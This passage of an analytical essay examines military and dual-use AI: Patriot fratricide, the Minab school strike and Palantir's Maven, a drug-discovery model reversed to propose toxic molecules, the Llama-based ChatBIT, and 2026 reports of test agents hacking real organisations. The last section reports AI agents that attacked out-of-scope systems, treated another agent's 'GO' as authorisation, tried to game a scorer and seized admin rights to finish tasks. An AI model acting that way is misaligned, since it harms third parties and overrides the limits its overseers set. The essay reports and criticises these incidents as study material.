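The computer may still have been right almost every time. The Defense Science Board points out that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions within reach of some 60 batteries, so the batteries could have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If the computer made one error per million observations, it would make two mistakes in two million. But Iraq fired so few missiles at the defended areas that two mistakes made up nearly a fifth of the engagements.

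### Faults in the design and faults in the orders

The inquiries found causes in the equipment, the orders and the way the Army prepared its crews.

| Cause | Aircraft | Where it lay |
|---|---|---|
| Missile criteria that a descending aircraft could fit | Tornado | Patriot software |
| IFF failure that the cockpit did not show | Tornado | Aircraft design |
| False missile track | F/A-18 | Radar and software |
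| Automatic launch once a launcher was ready | F/A-18 | Software, and the choice of mode |
| Self-defence rules that did not protect a misclassified aircraft | Tornado | Orders |
| Flight routes planned without regard to Patriot positions | Tornado | Orders |
| Habit of firing early and trusting the system | Both | Doctrine and training |
| Missing radio equipment and Mode 1 codes | Tornado | Preparation |

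The Army had been warned about several of these problems. According to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000, and more simulated attacks on friendly forces followed in April 2002. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's computer could misclassify what it tracked, but the crews' training covered little of this. In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army against relying on the automatic mode. A member of the team that later investigated told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

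After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers had specifically approved the shot. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval. No more ballistic missiles came during the invasion, so nobody found out what harm the restriction might have done. An earlier failure suggests how serious that harm could have been. In 1991, a Patriot battery with a timing error in its software failed to stop an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia.

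The Army later added satellite radio at battalion headquarters and changed the software to identify and classify objects better. It also tested a larger coordination centre to make firing decisions. The British inquiry's reviewing officer recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. Patriot trainees now learn to question the computer's classification.

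These changes did not eliminate the problem. During a test of new Patriot software a few years after the invasion, Hawley's team found that simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". In 2013 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, judged that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents were still occurring in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

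### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school, in southern Iran, stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Missiles hit it on the first day of the American and Israeli attack on the country. The most detailed account of the Pentagon's investigation is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which the Los Angeles Times published in September and based largely on unnamed officials, some of them directly involved in the investigation. According to this account, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds, and some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

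Other evidence supports that attribution. Stewart and Ali reported in March, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, that American forces were attacking naval targets in the south while Israel concentrated on missile sites in the west. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry concluded that month that American forces had carried out the strike. By late September the government had neither published the full investigation nor publicly accepted responsibility, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. In July President Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike.

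The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Earlier figures were higher. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) gave at least 175, and Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported Iranian claims of 168 to 180, which nobody outside the government had yet confirmed.

The site became a target because American records were out of date. The school grounds belonged to the naval base until 2015. Satellite images indicate that the school had separate walls and entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The military's classification of the site had therefore been wrong for about nine years, perhaps longer. The school also had a website and appeared by name on online maps.

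At least one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. Nobody corrected the site's classification in that database, and Central Command received data listing the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

Several later checks could have caught the mistake. The government wanted an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left less time to review each one. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No member of those teams reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had chosen to leave them out of planning. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were not compulsory. The officials could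 not say whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Its findings are not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on them. A senior official said the United States does not target civilians. That may be true about commanders' intent, but it does not address the finding about verification.

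Iran may also be partly to blame. An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that the school served the children of Revolutionary Guard naval personnel, and that its location showed how Iran uses civilians as shields. But even if Iran failed in its duty to protect the children, they remained civilians, and the United States still had to verify the target.

### What Maven is known to have done

The officials said an AI-enabled system did help prepare the strike. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 kinds of data so that staff can view possible targets and coordinate attacks. Someone entered the school site into Maven with the outdated classification, and the site eventually became one of the targets recommended for the first day. Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list preparation that used to take hours. Lawyers, commanders and launch crews normally join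 the process after the lists are prepared.

The wrong classification came from the intelligence records, not from Maven. The officials complain that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information, though they don't know why the staff expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agree that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but say that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms.

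Nobody has established that an AI model chose the school, since "recommended" could describe a decision by staff working with Maven's output. There is no public evidence that the software malfunctioned. American forces reportedly used Claude in the Iran war, but those reports do not connect it with this strike.

After Minab, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. If so, software can do part of the check that staff thought Maven was doing. It is uncertain whether the functions would have flagged the school, because that depends on whether they would have had access to the 2019 note or recent images.

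### Whether human error clears the machine

People made mistakes in all three strikes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired without waiting, and an Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop the interceptor that hit the F/A-18. At Minab, people failed to correct a record, cut the staff who might have questioned it and demanded too many targets too quickly. A defender of the machines can add that Patriot's computer applied the criteria it contained, and that no one has shown that Maven did anything other than what Palantir designed it to do. Even if both systems worked as designed, their designs might have made the mistakes more likely.

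Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that military investigators define software failure too narrowly, as code that does not meet its requirements. His clearest example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out during a fight by comparing readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, had argued for displaying this rate in the 1970s, but his managers refused. They had some good reasons, including limited screen space and the danger of overloading operators with information.

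Ding traces both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootdowns to a development process in which contractors collected most of the users' comments too late to change the basic design. The warnings about Patriot came before the deaths, which helps answer the concern that anyone who searches a complicated system after an accident will find flaws in it.

Patriot systems with different crews attacked friendly aircraft in exercises before the war, during it and in tests afterwards, which is strong evidence that the cause went beyond a few careless operators. Hawley also traces the crews' failures to decisions by trainers and commanders, so not all the blame falls on the software. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If he is right, an operator in the control station adds little protection, even though the rules treat the operator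 as the decision-maker.

The case against Maven's design is weaker because there is no similar record of repeated errors. The clearest design fault at Minab was in the databases, where an analyst could record that a military site had changed without changing the targeting data. Maven may have contributed by making preparation so fast that staff had fewer chances to notice the mistake, while some of them assumed that Maven was checking for them. This resembles the automation bias among Lavender's reviewers, although the officials describe staff at Minab trusting a check that may not have existed. Even if investigators confirm this account, commanders would still be responsible for how much they relied on Maven.

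### What a narrower permission could have prevented

The crew already had no general permission to shoot at aircraft, so an order forbidding it would not have saved the Tornado. Requiring confirmation from headquarters before they fired at anti-radiation missiles probably would have saved it, but communications were so poor that a real missile might have destroyed the battery while they asked. The inquiry preferred tighter criteria in the computer, which would have left the written permission unchanged but reduced the number of friendly aircraft that could be mistaken for missiles.

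A Patriot shot down the F/A-18 after commanders had narrowed the permission. Keeping the launchers on standby was meant to give people a second decision, but in automatic mode, bringing a launcher to ready also allowed it to fire. In semi-automatic mode, somebody would have had to authorise the shot separately. That might not have saved White if Central Command's version is correct, because the people who would have authorised it also believed they saw a missile.

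A ban on attacking schools would not have helped at Minab, because the law already contained one and the targeting records did not identify the building as a school. A limit of zero civilian deaths would probably have failed too, if planners took their estimate from the same records. A narrower permission that set a standard of evidence could have worked. For example, commanders could have allowed strikes on fixed sites only after an analyst had examined an image from the past year for signs of civilian use. Checking 1,000 targets at 20 minutes each would take 40 analysts a little over eight hours. The football pitch and the separate entrance would have given an analyst good reason to question the target, but the analyst would also have needed the authority to take it off the list.

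## Civilian models turned to weapons work

Engineers built Patriot for war, and officers wrote orders about when it could fire. Other systems that could help to kill people began as civilian products whose makers had not permitted harmful use. Two cases count against the control claim, which holds that withholding permission is enough to prevent harm. A small American drug company found that its own software could search for poisons as readily as for medicines. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military presented an intelligence assistant that they had built on a language model whose licence forbade military use.

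### A drug company's experiment

In 2020, Spiez Convergence, a biennial Swiss conference for scientists and arms-control officials, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how AI for drug discovery could be misused. The company looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes what the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, did next.

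The company's software proposes new molecules and scores them, normally giving lower scores to those it predicts to be toxic. Urbina and Ekins made it give them higher scores instead and left it running overnight. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules. They included a known nerve agent, other known chemical weapons and many new substances, some of which the software rated as more toxic than the nerve agent. Urbina found the output much like the company's ordinary work.

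The two men stopped without narrowing the list further, uneasy that they might already have crossed an ethical line. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. They presented the result at the 2021 conference, published a commentary on it with colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 and briefed the White House.

The software's dangerous capacity came with its civilian design, because it had to recognise poisons to keep them out of medicines. Nallur worried that a coding error could reverse a robot's priorities, but Urbina and Ekins reversed their software's priorities deliberately. This took a little programming and required no permission from anyone outside the company.

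It is less clear what the experiment proved about weapons, because nobody has checked its toxicity predictions. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer research, argues that the danger is how easily the researchers redirected the software, whether or not these molecules are toxic. That goes a little too far, because a redirected search is dangerous only if some of its results are right. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what seemed possible in theory. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, thought that such software could still speed up a weapons programme.

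Spiez Laboratory, which co-organised the conference, took a middle position. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as a wake-up call, but notes that established chemical weapons would be easier to produce than new ones. The new candidates therefore add less to the danger than their number suggests.

The law already covers these molecules. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states had joined by 2022, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including chemicals not yet discovered. The ban alone has not stopped attackers from using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war and in assassinations. It has worked much better where inspectors could enforce it, and states have destroyed more than 99% of the stockpiles they declared. Inspectors can count shells and drums of chemicals, but someone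 could use a drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules overnight and return it to medical research by morning, leaving no stockpile to inspect.

### ChatBIT and the licence it broke

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals could decide who used its software. Meta gave up most of that control in 2023, when it began releasing its Llama language models as open-weight models. It published the weights, so other people could download, modify and run the models themselves.

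Meta tried to keep some control through the licence. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* makes users promise not to use the model for purposes that include "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Read literally, the ban covers much more than weapons and would stop an army from using Llama to summarise a repair manual.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used Llama 2 for military work anyway. The report, which Dawn published as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), describes a paper published that June by six researchers, some of them from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body. They took a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights and trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. The result, ChatBIT, was meant to process intelligence and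 answer questions for people making operational decisions. The researchers hoped to extend it to strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

The researchers claimed that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Reuters could not confirm what it could do. In a separate paper, two researchers at a state-owned aircraft manufacturer described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic jamming from aircraft.

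There is no public evidence that ChatBIT has harmed anyone, so the case shows only that a prohibition failed to prevent military use. That counts against the control claim, because the researchers went ahead even though Meta had withheld permission in writing. It doesn't count against the causal claim, since the researchers' own institutes presumably approved the project.

### Why the ban had so little force

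The model underlying ChatBIT takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone who has the file can copy it and run it offline. Meta cannot see what people ask a downloaded model or what it answers, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. It would therefore usually learn of a breach only if the users revealed it, as the Chinese researchers did by publishing. Meta cannot recall the file, and it would struggle to enforce a court order against a Chinese military institute. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, sees the same difficulty with the military ban on Llama 3 (RSIS, 2025).

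Training a model to refuse offers little more protection, because users can retrain a downloaded model not to refuse. The later policy for Llama 4, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, forbids users to remove safety measures, but Meta cannot see whether they obey that rule either.

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, but it knew who had the model and could decline to supply the next version. Copies of Meta's Llama model, by contrast, can reach people who have never dealt with the company.

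Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A spokesperson said the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (pieces of text) used to train most such models.

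Pineau's comparison is misleading because the Chinese researchers did not need trillions of tokens. Meta had already done that part of the training and published the resulting model. A much smaller set of examples can change a model's behaviour considerably, as the 6,000 coding exchanges did with GPT-4o. Her doubt is more reasonable if she meant that this extra training was unlikely to turn a small, ageing model into a good military adviser.

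The point about Llama 2's age was fair in 2024 and is stronger now. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) describes the Chinese models published by DeepSeek and Moonshot as "uncomfortably close to the American frontier". A Chinese military laboratory no longer needs Llama 2, and keeping Llama private might only have delayed projects like ChatBIT. But the model's age affects only how much the breach mattered, and the licence still did not prevent it.

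### An exception for friendly armies

Within days of the Reuters report, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that American defence and security agencies could use Llama, as could contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta had denied this permission to everyone else, and Gizmodo described the announcement as a shift away from the company's own policy. Clegg's post does not mention ChatBIT. Some of the 14 partner companies it names had already started work, so the Reuters report probably did not cause the announcement, though it may have affected the timing.

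The exception covered very different kinds of work. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Scale AI was adapting it to help security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, which is much closer to target analysis. Meta's original ban had treated both as military use.

Lockheed Martin and the Academy of Military Science could hold identical files, but only Lockheed Martin now had permission to use them for military work. The ban had probably restrained Lockheed Martin more, because Meta could sue an American contractor and the contractor had commercial reasons to respect a licence. A prohibition on an open-weight model therefore mainly restrains the users who are easiest to hold to account, and they may not be the users the developer worries about.

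Meta later extended the exception to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*). The Llama 4 policy still contained the ban, but government agencies without an exception could write to Meta to request one. Like Australian credit law, the policy combined a general prohibition with permissions for approved users.

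### The case for open weights

Armed forces have practical reasons to want open models. Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, explains that they can run Llama without sending sensitive data through another company, train it on their classified material and install it on devices in the field. They can also keep using a version they like, whatever its developer later decides. If a model refuses too many lawful questions, they can retrain it themselves to answer them, whereas the Pentagon had to negotiate with OpenAI about how its models would behave.

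That independence also removes limits a supplier might have imposed, such as OpenAI's cloud-only clause. A unit that wanted to control forty armed drones could load a small open-weight model onto each one, and no supplier's filter would block it. An American unit would still need the approvals in Directive 3000.09.

Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sees one entity having too much control as the greatest risk from AI. In an essay that August, he also argued that restricting access to foreign open models would not work, and that the US government should help American ones become the best in the world. According to Fortune (2025), supporters of open release also say it speeds up innovation and lets more people look for faults, while critics fear that criminals and terrorists will use the models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

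Companies on both sides have a commercial interest in their position. Zuckerberg has said that Meta does not rely on selling access to its models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic do sell access. The argument about concentrated power is still serious, particularly after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but it does not resolve the concern about dangerous knowledge. Spreading a capability widely makes people safer only if it helps defenders at least as much as attackers, which may be true of finding software faults but false of making a pathogen.

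In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). This standard software licence has no list of forbidden uses, so any army could use the model without breaching it, although export laws might still apply. Amanda Brock, who runs the British industry body OpenUK, says Muse Glimmer's licensing is "markedly different from Llama" (Saini, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026). A military ban had always been hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that Llama was open source. Fortune (2024) notes that the Linux Foundation's definition of open-source AI requires that anyone can reuse and improve a model.

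### Safeguards that depend on what a model can do

A developer that cannot control who uses a model can still test what the model would enable the most dangerous users to do, and use the results to decide how to release it. Developers report such tests in system cards, documents that accompany new models.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by people who could use the internet and a version of the model without safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training, so it added filters against a narrow range of answers and tightened security around the model's weights. It did this without concluding that the model was definitely dangerous.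 OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 by treating ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks online, as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

These safeguards apply whatever purpose the user states. Someone who claims to be developing a vaccine goes through the same filter as everyone else, unless the company has checked who they are and granted an exemption. Llama's policy instead relied on users to have acceptable purposes and keep their promises.

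Filters are little use on an open-weight model, because whoever runs it can leave them out. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tested the model a hostile user could build as well as the one it planned to publish. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that it still fell short of the level that would have called for the stronger safeguards.

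Meta now reports on model capability too. The model card for Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* covers chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Axios reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. The decision whether to publish Muse Glimmer serves as the safeguard against misuse that the list of forbidden uses was supposed to provide for Llama.

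Testing before release matters a great deal for open-weight models. If a closed model proves more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can add a filter the next day. Published weights stay available, and somebody may later find better ways to train the model or connect it to more powerful tools. An open-weight model therefore needs a wider safety margin than a closed model with the same test score.

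### What the safeguards cost

Medicine and weapons research can involve the same chemistry. Before its experiment, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had used its software to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as the nerve agent, because these drugs can help people with illnesses such as Alzheimer's. A filter that blocked the whole subject would have obstructed that work, and it could also hinder a military laboratory developing an antidote or a better detector. The models' refusals similarly frustrated the veterans who asked about explosives and terrorist tactics.

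Vetting users avoids some of this. Urbina, Ekins and their co-authors proposed waiting lists that would require researchers to prove their credentials before getting access to the most easily misused models, data or code. They also suggested restricting use of the software to a controlled interface, which could limit how many molecules each user generated. But a drug company might then have to send its most valuable ideas through somebody else's computers, and a student at a little-known university might wait longer than a professor at a famous one. Outside scientists would also find it harder to check a developer's claims about a model they could not inspect.

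*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* suggests restricting the data instead. This would work even for a model that anyone can download, but software trained on less data about poisons may also be worse at keeping them out of medicines. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks regulation could be premature until somebody shows that such software would readily help to produce weapons. However, officials can relax a vetting scheme if the danger proves small, but nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have copied. This is a good reason for caution about the few models that could help cause mass deaths, but a much weaker reason to restrict ordinary drug-discovery software.

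Most military uses of AI fall outside these tests. A model like ChatBIT, which sorts intelligence and answers commanders' questions, needs no special knowledge of biology or chemistry. It could score low on every risk that Muse Glimmer's card covers and still help an officer choose a house to bomb, or mistakenly direct him to the wrong one.

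## AI agents that broke into systems without authorisation

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a conference about a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from destroying targets. He later said he had misspoken, and that the story was a thought experiment and the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

In 2026 AI developers disclosed real cases of AI agents breaking into companies that nobody had asked them to attack. These agents are language models that use software tools and carry out long tasks by themselves. They went outside their orders because doing so seemed to help them finish the job. None of them was a weapon, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The cases differ from the strike at Minab, where American forces hit the site their orders named but the record of what stood there was wrong.

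### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack so it can decide which safeguards they need. In one of these tests, ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. About 95% of those that later caused trouble ran on an unreleased research model OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

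The agents' instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness in the assigned program and warned that any other approach would fail, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had also tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, although they could install software through an internal service. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

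Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and some looked for ways to cheat. They turned the internal service into a message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

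Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also found a paper about ExploitGym online and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands inside its production systems, took credentials and copied private code and data. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

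Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. One hesitated because its task was to attack the assigned target, "not external HF". Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued, writing "GO authorization arrived!" Nobody with authority had approved anything. Arkin's governor would have required coded messages from two people before it acted against a prohibition, whereas this agent relied on another agent's message. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". The same instructions restrained some agents but not others running on the same models.

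### What OpenAI missed and what it changed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity, but those on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI rebuilt an internal service after it crashed in early July, then resumed testing on 7 July. It connected its agents with the Hugging Face breach only on 20 July, after other agents had gained administrator rights over one of its own research clusters.

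OpenAI then shut down the research model, locked away its weights and restricted internet access from its research systems. It now requires software to monitor the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to report broken tasks or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents without authority.

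The outside investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They could not run the main model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the enormous transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and they warn that it may have described the agents too charitably. But OpenAI's own account matches theirs on the central point, even though it embarrasses the company.

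### Claude and the three organisations

The attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs.

Anthropic had asked the models to find a flag by breaking into another machine in a fictional scenario. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where to look. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

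Three models that reached real systems behaved differently from one another. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target in its exercise, so it attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real but carried on, twice reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. It had written that publishing the code on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the computers was 2026. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

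Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure to give the models the right values. That explanation fits Mythos 5 fairly well, because the model acted on a false belief that its instructions encouraged, although Anthropic also criticises how far it went. It fits Opus 4.7 badly, because that model worked out the truth and kept attacking. The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't show how often a model that reached a real system would hold back.

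Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, notified the organisations it could reach, and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its testing partners. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

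### Tests by outside evaluators

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that agents run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 such actions, with no known harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, so Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". According to IT Brief UK, the institute explained that the agent had persistently pursued its assigned objective in ways its operators had not foreseen.

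Anthropic tentatively suggested that more advanced models might respond better, because only its newest model stopped without prompting. The three incidents involved different tasks, so they are weak evidence for this, and outside tests of GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, give some reason to doubt it.

*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, summarises tests from OpenAI's system card. Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks against people who maintain open-source programs. Such attacks reach their victims through software they trust. Astra created fake identities, and it sometimes asked for permission and continued without receiving human approval. An agent that does this is in practice following the permissive default rule, under which silence counts as consent.

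### Permission for an act and permission for a target

A defender of the causal claim can reply that the harm still began with a permission. The testers had told the agents to hack and had switched off filters that would probably have blocked many of the attacks. If OpenAI had not run ExploitGym that week, those agents would not have attacked Hugging Face.

The reply is mistaken because permission for a kind of act does not extend to every target. A warrant to search one flat gives the police no authority to search the flat next door, even though they would not have entered the building without it. OpenAI had permitted hacking only against the assigned program and through the specified weakness, but the attack on Hugging Face was against another target and used other means.

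| Agents | Permitted target | What they made of the real target |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | One assigned program | Many recognised that it was out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A fictional company | Recognised it as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A fictional company | Suspected it was real, then dismissed the idea |
| Anthropic's research model | A fictional company | Took it for a simulation, then recognised it and stopped |

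The Claude cases are less clear because the prompt set no limits on where to look. Under a permissive default, Claude was allowed to attack anything it could reach. But Anthropic thought the models could reach only fictional systems, so it had not considered whether to allow attacks on real companies. At most, its silence gave weak permission. It had no authority to give more, because only the owners of those systems could permit a break-in. In the OpenAI case, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, which affects how much blame OpenAI deserves but does not make the break-in authorised.

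Agents had also overstepped in tasks that did not involve hacking. OpenAI's technical report describes a training run on 8 May in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to get onto the internet by attacking the internal service. Another agent had to set a particular time for a post on a practice social media site, but the site had no control for doing so. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine and changed the time.

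Training rewarded the second agent for finishing the task, and OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI had therefore unintentionally encouraged models to overstep. Rewarding an act by accident is different from saying that it is allowed, though a defender might still call the reward a permission because it changed what the model did, much as the insecure code examples changed GPT-4o.

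The defender is right that people accepted some of the risk. AISI knowingly combined open internet access with disabled filters, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert. Both resemble an officer who fields a drone knowing it makes mistakes. How much risk they accepted depends on what they knew, and OpenAI says the leaders who handled its July outage did not understand that the agents were coordinating.

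The evidence here supports the control claim somewhat more than the causal claim. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, which encourage models to stay within bounds. Models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. Stating the limits clearly may prevent most of this harm. But even if seven agents had joined the July attack instead of 700, those seven could still have shared what they found with every agent that read the message board.

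### How far this applies to weapons

The incidents are weak evidence of how often a weapon would exceed its orders, because the testers were measuring how well the models could attack, and OpenAI gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow. Unlike the drone in Hamilton's story, the agents did not turn on their operators. In a summary of the METR investigation under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents tried to trick the automated scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

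Most weapons also have few ways to carry out a task. A Patriot interceptor can hit the wrong aircraft, but it cannot switch to another method. A drone with one warhead and a fixed search area can do little except fly, wait and fire. A language model that commands forty drones, reads intelligence databases and writes its own programs has many more options, and its commander is less likely to have thought of them all.

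Military hacking is much closer to the tests. A military hacking agent would probably run without filters that block attacks, as the test agents did, so in that respect the tests are closer to military use than to an ordinary commercial product. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work already allowed offensive cyber operations, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber weapons.

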